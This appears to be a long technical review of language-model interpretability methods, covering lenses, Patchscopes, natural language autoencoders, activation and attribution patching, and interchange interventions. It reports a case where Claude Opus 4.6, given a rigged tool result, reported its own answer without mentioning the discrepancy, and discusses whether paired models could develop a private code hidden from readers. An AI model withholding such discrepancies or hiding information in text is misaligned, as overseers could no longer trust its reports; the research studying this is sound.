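Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs (i, j) accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians. They rebuilt the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the grid cells where the expected concept ranked in the top ten. The average count across six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1. Most of the gain came from tasks such as translation and the order of arithmetic operations. On two-step factual questions, the count stayed about the same, at 16.4 compared with 16.6.

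A variant called the R-lens changes how derivatives pass back through the layers, so that less error builds up. *U-Space* (2026) says it reads earlier layers more cleanly. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that this does not change the model's forward pass. So if "spider" shows up five layers earlier with the R-lens, the model still computes it in the same place.

These lenses are also limited to ranking single tokens. For a question whose intermediate result was "photosynthesis", the Jacobian lens's closest reading was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" to get around this. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that the word would naturally complete. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and computed a direction that separates them from the passages for other words. The template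 lens gave "photosynthesis" in full, and it read intermediate results of up to four tokens about as well as single-token ones. But it is close to having a probe for each word, each word's direction takes a few hundred forward passes to build, and the lens sometimes gives the final answer instead of the intermediate result, as the tuned lens does.

A ranking also doesn't show how its words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear because the model is computing how many legs a spider has, or because it is processing text about eight spiders.

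Sometimes the lens shows what a computation is about but not its result. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied models that reason in writing about how to move through a grid. At each position and layer, they summed the probabilities that the Jacobian lens assigned to direction words. Where this total was high, a trained probe was better at predicting which of four moves the model would make if it had to answer at that point. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe reached 80% accuracy at the positions with the highest totals, while choosing the lens's top-ranked move gave 27%, where chance is 25%. A researcher could use the lens to choose a position and layer, then train a probe there.

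### Descriptions in sentences

Patchscopes, a method that Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to describe an activation in words. The researcher saves an activation from one prompt, such as one at the token "webs", then runs the model on a second prompt designed to elicit a description of a placeholder word. During this second run, the researcher replaces the residual stream at the placeholder with the saved activation, and the model generates text from there. The description can be a phrase of any length, and the researcher doesn't have to choose a vocabulary in advance.

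The model keeps computing after the researcher inserts the activation, which can make a value seem to exist at an earlier layer than it does in the original run. If a layer holds "animal" and "spins webs" but the model hasn't yet worked out "spider", the layers above the insertion point can compute it, and "spider" will appear in the description. The description can also be made up, a risk that Gurnee and colleagues see in free-text methods generally.

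The opposite failure can also occur, because a model may be unable to decode an activation inserted where it doesn't normally appear. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) inserted middle-layer activations where a copy of the model normally receives a token's embedding. Without further training, the copy produced nonsense.

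Their solution, which Anthropic published in May 2026, trains two copies of the model together. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

```
loss = average of ‖ h − reconstructor(z) ‖²
```

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation and 1 if it is always exact. They first train both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. The final scores are between 0.6 and 0.8.

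A high score means that the text carries enough information for this particular reconstructor to recover much of the vector. A person may still be unable to find that information in the text, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the text's ordinary meaning.

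The score also doesn't guarantee that the description is true. The verbalizers made false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as the reconstructions improved. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a specific source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

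A good reconstruction could also miss the intermediate result. Gurnee and colleagues estimate that the concepts read with the Jacobian lens account for at most about 10% of an activation's variance. A description with a score of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so it could leave out "spider" and still get that score. And since the verbalizer is a whole language model, it can infer "spider" from clues in the activation, as Patchscopes can.

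These descriptions are probably most useful for suggesting what to test. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool. The researchers then estimated the causal effects of the model's internal features and found that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the question.

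### Steering with vectors that the logit lens cannot read

An activation can also strongly affect the output without containing anything that looks like an answer. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which capture a task such as giving the opposite of a word. To make one, Nadaf averaged a model's activations over 15 prompts that included solved examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the residual stream on a new prompt that has no examples can make the model perform the task.

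Nadaf tested steering and the logit lens on 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, expecting steering to fail wherever the lens couldn't find the answer. Steering counted as a success if the model got more than 10% of answers right. The lens counted as a success if, at its best layer, the right answer was in its top ten more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded and the lens failed in ten, while the reverse happened in only three.

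Better readout methods recovered some of the answers. A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each entry of the activation, made the answer readable in one of the 14 cases in that check. A nonlinear probe, tested against a control task, recovered the answer in five of the original ten cases, but every method failed in the other five.

Nadaf took these lens readings from runs without the added vector, so they show that the answer was unreadable before steering. That is less striking than if the answer had been unreadable while the model was producing it. Adding the vector made the answers much more readable in some Mistral cases but changed the readings very little in Llama and Gemma, even though steering worked just as well in those models.

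The vectors themselves also looked incoherent through the logit lens, even some that produced the right answer more than 90% of the time. Nadaf concludes that they encode an instruction to carry out a computation, not its result. The vectors worked best when added at layers 2 to 8, but answers became readable only at layers 28 to 32. If models represent their own instructions in a similar way, a lens could show the result of a step but miss the much earlier point where the model selected the operation.

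## How does activation patching test whether a layer's contents are used?

Researchers use activation patching to test whether a model's later layers depend on what a probe or lens finds. The method needs two prompts and three forward passes. A common pair is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Paris" and "Rome".

- In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
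- In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records the logits for "Paris" and "Rome".
- In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but at one layer and position the researcher overwrites the residual stream with the vector from the clean run. The remaining layers then run as usual.

The Colosseum prompt is labeled "corrupted", but nothing is wrong with it. If the patched run gives "Paris", the copied vector contains something that the later layers use to choose the city.

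*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a browser tool built for non-experts. At layer 20 in the column above "Tower", the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that cell's residual stream into the Colosseum run at the same layer changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This is good evidence that the model uses the vector. But, as with Patchscopes, the layers above the patch may have done some of the computation, so the model may not have settled on "Paris" by layer 20.

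### A map of layers and positions

One patched run tests one cell of the grid, so the researcher repeats it for every layer and position and colours each cell by how much the output changed. For the eleven-token spider prompt and a sixty-layer model, that takes 660 patched runs. The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves out examples that fail this condition.

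Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes such a map for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the answer. In the lower layers, the patches that restore "Mary" as the answer are in the column of the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last column, skipping the columns in between.

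Both ends of this map were predictable. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the changed name, and after the last layer, the model uses only the final position to make its prediction. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes the same point about its own near-perfect recovery at the output position in late layers. The useful information is in the middle of the map, which shows which positions the information about the name passes through and at which layers it moves.

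The map still doesn't show what the model transfers. Nanda describes two possibilities that would produce the same map. The model could work out in the column of the second "John" that this name is a repeat, then send that result to the last column. Or it could send the name itself to the last column and compare it with the earlier names there.

Intermediate results raise the same problem. Suppose the corrupted version of the spider prompt differs only at "webs". A patch in that column would work at the first layer because it carries the clue, and it might work at layer 30 because it carries "spider". The map wouldn't show at which layer the model computed "spider" from the clue. To find that layer, researchers have to change only the part of the vector that represents "spider".

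### Scoring a patch

Patches often move the output only part of the way, so researchers need a scale. Let LD be the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalized recovery is

```
recovery = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)
```

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The patch raises the logit difference by 4.5, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 6, so the recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean value. Recovery can also be negative or greater than 1.

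A patch can get a positive score just by damaging the model. If it makes "Paris" and "Rome" equally unlikely, the logit difference is 0 and the recovery is 2/6, or 0.33, although the patch has restored no information about Paris. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by counting a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise looking at the two logits separately, which would show "Rome" falling without any rise in "Paris".

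### Denoising and noising

The patches so far copy an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the clean answer. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run, and tests whether the model still gives the clean answer without the original activation.

The two directions can give different results for the same component. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that produces the answer from the outputs of A and B. In one version C needs correct outputs from both A and B, and in the other it needs a correct output from only one of them.

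| Patch | C needs A and B | C needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone | Answer stays wrong, because B is still corrupted | Answer comes back |
| Noise A alone | Answer breaks | Answer survives, because B is still clean |

Patching C itself changes the answer in every case. But a researcher who only denoises will miss A and B when C needs both, and one who only noises will miss them when either one is enough for C.

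A successful denoising patch shows that an activation is sufficient, given what the two prompts have in common. A successful noising patch shows that it is necessary, given the rest of the clean run. Neither result implies the other, and a failed patch in one direction is only weak evidence that the component doesn't matter. For instance, if a model keeps one copy of 21 above the 17 and another above the "=", noising one copy may leave the final answer at 49. Real models have such backups, which can mislead researchers about which layers matter.

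Another of Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up examples shows why researchers can learn little from denoising about when the earlier steps happened. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" into the column of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompt is two random words. Noising either embedding, the head or the neuron breaks the answer. Denoising a single component restores the answer only if that component is the neuron, because the neuron's saved value already reflects the head's output. Similarly, a vector copied from layer 20 includes the results of all the clean computation that fed into it.

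### From mediation analysis to causal tracing

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may affect a patient's health directly, and also indirectly by causing headaches for which the patient takes aspirin. The aspirin is then called a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators.

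Their example was gender bias in "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio. They measured the indirect effect through one neuron by keeping "nurse" in the prompt but setting the neuron to the value it has when the prompt contains "man", which is the same procedure as activation patching. Much of the effect was concentrated in a small share of the components.

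Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use patches to test hypotheses about what an activation represents. They start with a hypothetical network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. If the network first computes x + y and stores the sum at some location, copying that location's contents from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location stored only x, the patched run should give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and if it stored the total, the run should give 15.

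This is a much stricter test than checking whether a patch restores the original answer, because the predicted answer of 12 belongs to neither prompt. Geiger and colleagues, who call this method an interchange intervention, applied it to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A BERT model that got 88% of these judgments right partly matched the intermediate steps of a logical procedure for the task, but a simpler recurrent network that got 46% right did not.

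Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used denoising to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, a method they called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They corrupted prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring just the residual stream vector at layer 15 for the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

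Meng and colleagues then restored the residual stream while holding the later MLPs in that column at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the low layers hold the subject's name in a form the MLPs still have to process, and that this processing is largely complete by the higher layers. They proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies these facts to the end of the prompt.

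### From a whole layer to a single path

The residual stream is a sensible place to start because relatively few patches cover the whole grid. But each patch replaces everything the model has added to that cell so far, so it can't show which layer added the part that matters. Patching the output of one attention block or one MLP replaces only what that component adds. Researchers can narrow the search further by patching a single attention head. GPT-2 small has 144 of them.

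Patching an attention head can affect components in all later layers. Suppose that patching head A changes a later component C. A may pass its information to an intermediate component B, which passes it on to C, or A may act on C directly while B only strengthens or weakens the signal. Ordinary patching of A can't distinguish these cases. Path patching can, because it changes A's output only where a chosen later component receives it.

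*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about John and Mary. The corrupted prompts had three unrelated names. Wang and colleagues started at the output, looking for heads that directly affect the logits at the last position. To find them, they replaced each head's contribution along routes that go through no other attention head. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly increased the model's preference for the right name. The researchers called these name mover heads because they attend to a name and copy it. Two others, the negative name movers, reduced the model's preference for the right name.

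Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary". A head sets its attention weights by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with vectors at earlier positions. To find out what shapes the name movers' queries, they patched only the routes from earlier heads to those queries. They found four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, and called them S-inhibition heads. Working further back, they found heads that detect the repetition in the column of the second "John". The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

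The circuit's S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where the effect in Nanda's map moves to the last column. They transfer the result of a comparison that the model has already made in the column of the second "John". The residual-stream map showed in which layers this transfer happens, but researchers had to patch individual heads and paths to identify what was transferred.

### How the choice of corruption changes the result

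Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts with random noise, while Wang and colleagues swapped in other names. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much this choice matters. They patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped the subject for a similar one, using 145 pairs of prompts, the peak almost disappeared. Across the settings they tried, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the swapped prompts gave sharper peaks.

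Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. On normal sentences about John and Mary, the name mover heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names reversed their roles but kept this pattern. With noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference on swapped prompts (1.04) but only about half on noisy ones (0.49). They therefore recommend swapped prompts wherever a suitable pair exists.

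The evidence for a narrow band of fact-retrieving layers is also weaker because Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring MLPs at once, which Zhang and Nanda found sharpens the peak. In the original setting, restoring 3, 5 or 10 adjacent MLPs together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects of restoring them one by one. Restoring single layers showed only a weak peak at layer 15. A result from a ten-layer window therefore shouldn't be attributed to its middle layer.

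Patching with swapped prompts traces only what differs between the two prompts. Replacing the spider with a scorpion in the spider prompt would not trace the number of legs, because both have eight. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", changing the subject to "The Louvre" traces the landmark, and translating the prompt into Italian traces the language. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the prompt "The number of a's in apple is" and changes the word to "ada" in one version and the letter to "p" in another. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", their patches missed most of the name movers, but when they changed the names in the first clause, almost every method found all three.

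### How the metric changes the result

Zhang and Nanda also compared logit difference with the probability of the right answer. For each metric, they added up the effects of MLP patches over all layers and divided the total for the subject's last token by the total for its middle tokens. With swapped prompts, this ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so which tokens had the larger total effect depended on the metric.

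Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In the corrupted sentences about John and Mary, the original answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. One of the two negative name movers went undetected for this reason.

The choice of metric can also change the layer at which an effect seems to occur. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 27% to 73%, depending on where it starts. When Heimersheim and Nanda ran a patching sweep on GPT-2 medium with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, a modest rise in logit difference around layer 17 appeared as a jump in probability. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, where its logit passed those of the last tokens ranked above it. A researcher could conclude that the model finds the answer around either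 layer, although no single layer made a decisive contribution to the logits.

They recommend computing several metrics, since this takes almost no extra computation once the patched run is done. When the metrics disagree, they advise trusting logit difference most, because it changes gradually and isn't affected by components that raise the logits of both candidate answers equally. For exploring a model, they recommend prompts that differ in one small respect. To confirm a proposed circuit, they recommend varying everything the circuit should handle, noising all the components outside it, and checking that the model still gives the right answers.

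### Attribution patching

Each patch takes a forward pass, so fine-grained searches need a great many. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 passes. Patching individual neurons takes far more. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

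Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects at once. Let a be an activation in the run that receives the patch, δ the difference between the saved activation and a, and M the metric, such as the logit difference. The true effect of the patch is M(a + δ) − M(a). For a small δ, the metric is close to a straight line:

```
M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + ∇M(a) · δ

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ
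```

The gradient ∇M(a) measures how fast the metric changes as each entry of a changes. The researcher needs two forward passes to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for every activation in the model. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum. Nanda estimated the speed-up at about 30,000 times for the heads of GPT-2 XL.

In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, the estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers. They were poor for the first MLP and for whole residual streams, where a patch makes a large change and a linear approximation is inaccurate. For a map of layers and positions, it is better to patch the residual stream exactly, which is practical because there are few combinations to test.

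Kramár and colleagues found two ways attribution patching can miss an important component. The first is saturation. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position, a tiny change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is close to zero even though the full patch might move all of that attention elsewhere. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the steps that follow.

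The second is cancellation. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 1.0 on the output and an indirect effect of −0.9 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.1. If the estimate exaggerates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is about zero. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. They then check the components with the largest estimates by real patching, which removes false positives.

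### The 2026 diagnosis and correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the remaining error to curvature. Take a metric M(a) = a², where the patch changes a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at a = 1 is 2, so the straight-line estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, half the true value. The next term of the Taylor expansion supplies the rest:

```
true effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder
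```

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of M. In the example H is 2, so the second term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the total to 8. For a real activation H is a very large matrix, but the formula uses only its product with δ. Researchers can compute this product by differentiating ∇M(a) · δ once more, without writing out H.

Most of this curvature comes from the layers above the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature gave errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

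When δ is large, the second-order term can overshoot. Zhang and Wang therefore also tested a version that divides the patch into five steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at each step. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The indirect-object task is the one about John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
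|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works very well on the first two rows but overshoots badly on the third unless the researcher uses several steps. It barely helps on factual questions, the kind most relevant to bridge entities. Zhang and Wang corrupted these prompts by replacing one token with a random one, which may produce larger changes than swapping a name. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-step correction lowered Llama's error from 19.5% to 7.8% on a number-comparison task that used the same corruption.

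They also propose dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the straight-line estimate to identify estimates that need checking. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of all flagged estimates were that far off. One GPT-2 head ranked seventh by real patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its ratio was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

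A later method uses a small number of exact patches instead of the extra derivatives. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the errors for many components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a sample of components exactly, take the median error, and add it to the estimates for the other components. In Gemma 2 9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to exactly patch the components with the largest estimates.

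A component's errors also tend to recur from one prompt to the next. On factual completion, corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error in each component's average effect over many prompts by 75% to 79%. These averages can help researchers choose which heads to examine, but researchers still need to patch a head to claim that it carries "spider" in a particular prompt.

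## How can one change a single intermediate value and leave the rest alone?

Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The number of legs on the animal that builds anthills is", copies the whole residual stream above "is" into a run on the spider prompt, and sees the answer change from 8 to 6. The copied vector may have contained "ant", the number 6, or only the clue "builds anthills", from which later layers computed "ant". The patch copied everything that differed between the two runs at that position, so the result doesn't show which value caused the change.

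### Prompts that predict a third answer

A better source prompt is about a different property of the ant, such as "The usual color of the animal that builds anthills is", which the model might normally complete with "black". If the patch moves only the animal, the model should now output 6, which is not the normal answer to either prompt. If the patch moves the source's answer, the model should output "black", and if it moves nothing useful, the model should still output 8.

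Arithmetic allows finer distinctions. Take "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =" as the target and "(5 + 25) * 3 + 1 =" as the source:

| What the patch moves | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 49 |
| The first number, 5 | (5 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 51 |
| The sum in the brackets, 30 | 30 × 2 + 7 = 67 |
| The product, 90 | 90 + 7 = 97 |
| The final answer | 91 |

An answer of 67 is hard to get by accident, so it is good evidence that the patch changed the sum and left the 2 and the 7 alone.

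This way of testing a model belongs to a theory called causal abstraction. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named intermediate values and matches each value to some part of the network. The algorithm is an accurate abstraction of the network if every change to one of those parts has the same effect as the matching change in the algorithm. Real networks rarely pass perfectly, so researchers report a score, the interchange intervention accuracy:

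```
accuracy = (pairs where the network's output after the swap
            equals the algorithm's output after the same swap)
           / (all pairs tested)
```

The score should be compared with a baseline, because a useless swap can score 50% on a true-or-false task. A swap that has no effect can also score well if the predicted answer for many pairs is the same before and after the swap. In their 2021 work on interchange interventions, Geiger and colleagues therefore focused on pairs in which the swap should change the output.

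### Learning which directions to swap

To move the sum without the other numbers, the researcher has to know which part of the vector represents it. There is some reason to hope such a part exists. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) changed the subject of sentences like "the actor will see the chef" and measured how each sentence's vector shifted in the language model ModernBERT. The same change of subject shifted the vector in nearly the same direction in different sentences, with an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means identical directions. If models store intermediate results this way, a researcher can replace one value by adding the same vector in any context.

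These directions usually don't line up with single neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that checks whether two inputs are both 1. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20° to get two hidden values, and outputs "yes" if the hidden values add up to more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), the hidden values are (−0.34, 0.94), and for (1, 1) they are (0.60, 1.28).

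A researcher might want to replace the first input of (0, 1) with the first input of (1, 1), which should make the network output "yes". Copying the first hidden value gives (0.60, 0.94), which adds up to 1.54, so the network outputs "no". This fails because each hidden value mixes both inputs, so the copy moved some of each. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the vectors become (0, 1) and (1, 1) again. Copying the first entry then gives (1, 1), and rotating forwards gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network outputs "yes".

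In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it by gradient descent. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

```
h' = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v
```

This swap sets the amount of the direction v in the target's activation to the amount in the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. If a value needs several directions, the method swaps the subspace they span. Training runs the swap on many pairs of prompts and adjusts the directions to make the model more likely to give the answer the algorithm predicts, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher chooses the layer, the position and the number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a later version, Boundless Distributed Alignment Search, which also learns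 the number of directions.

Geiger and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair for a match and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, the learned swap reached 100% interchange accuracy, while a brute-force search over swaps of whole groups of neurons reached at most 60%. Both figures are the best of three runs on training data, so they show what the method can fit rather than how well it generalizes.

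The next experiment used a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. Here too, a learned swap gave the predicted result 100% of the time, apparently by changing the relation between the two words, such as "a taxi is a kind of car". But a search within the learned subspace showed that it consisted almost entirely of separate representations of the two words. Swapping the part for one word gave the predicted result 97% to 98% of the time. The same check on the small network did no better than chance, so that network really had replaced the objects with the result of comparing them.

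This matters for finding the layer where a model computes a value. If a layer still holds 5 and 25 separately, a swap that moves both of them also turns 49 into 67, and the researcher may conclude that the model has already added them. High interchange accuracy shows that the model uses the swapped information, but it can't by itself show that the model has computed the value by that layer. Researchers also have to check that the subspace can't be split into parts that hold the inputs separately.

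### Swapping two lens coordinates

A learned swap needs many training pairs and some idea of the algorithm. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a swap that needs neither, because the Jacobian lens already supplies a direction for each token. Let v_s be the lens's vector for "spider" and v_t its vector for "ant". Then

```
V  = [ v_s  v_t ]
c  = V⁺ h
h' = h + V( σ(c) − c )
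```

The pseudoinverse V⁺ gives the coordinates c, the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to h. The function σ swaps these amounts, and the last line applies the change to the activation. The part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same.

For example, let v_s = (1, 0) and v_t = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that the activation contains three units of "spider" and one of "ant":

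```
h    = 3 (1, 0) + 1 (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 0.8)
c    = (3, 1)
σ(c) = (1, 3)
h'   = (3.6, 0.8) − 2 (1, 0) + 2 (0.6, 0.8) = (2.8, 2.4)
```

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. The dot product of h with v_t is 2.8, but most of that comes from the "spider" part of h, so it is much larger than the amount of "ant" in h.

Exchanging "spider" and "ant" at every position changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6. A test with countries makes it less likely that the "ant" direction simply contains some "6". The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and the same edit produced the correct answer for China each time, whereas a direction that contained only "Beijing" would have failed on the language and the continent.

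The method often fails, though. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and number words, the swap put the predicted answer first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had hardly detected, and swaps of number words failed most often. The model may compute with small numbers somewhere else, or the lens's vectors for number words may not match the model's representation of them. A failed swap of 21 would therefore be weak evidence that a model doesn't use 21.

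Changing the question can also make the predicted answer more distinctive. When asked for the first letter of the number of characters in a line, the model answered "F", for a number in the forties. Replacing the intermediate value for the forties with the one for the sixties changed the answer to "S". The edit involved only numbers, so the model must have turned the new number into a letter afterwards.

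The edit that replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the experiment on prose passages was a swap of this kind. It changed the model's answers to questions about the language, but not its continuation of the text or its detection of an inserted foreign sentence. Besides the language's name and famous authors, the questions also covered the word for "hello", where the answer changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro, where it changed from the peseta to the franc.

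The changed answers show that the swap was strong enough to have an effect, but the researchers applied it only to the question's tokens. The activations at the passage's tokens were unchanged, so attention could still retrieve "Spanish" from them. The experiment therefore shows that continuing the text didn't depend on the swapped directions at the question's tokens. It is weaker evidence that the task doesn't use those directions anywhere, which is closer to what Gurnee and colleagues conclude when they call such processing automatic.

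### Can a swap work through an idle pathway?

A swap that gives exactly the predicted answer may still misrepresent how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a network that copies a number x through three hidden units:

```
hidden = (x, 0, x)
output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x
```

Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit contains x but does not affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant.

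Suppose the target has x = 1 and the source has x = 5, and we swap them along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The target's hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's x, even though the unit that does the copying didn't change. The inputs differ by 4 on the disconnected unit, and the swap added half of that difference to the dormant unit. An optimizer that scores swaps only by their effect on the output would not penalize this one.

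Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, on the task in which the model has to say that John gave the bag to Mary. They trained two directions to carry information about which of the two names came first. One was in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other was in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, as intended.

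| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

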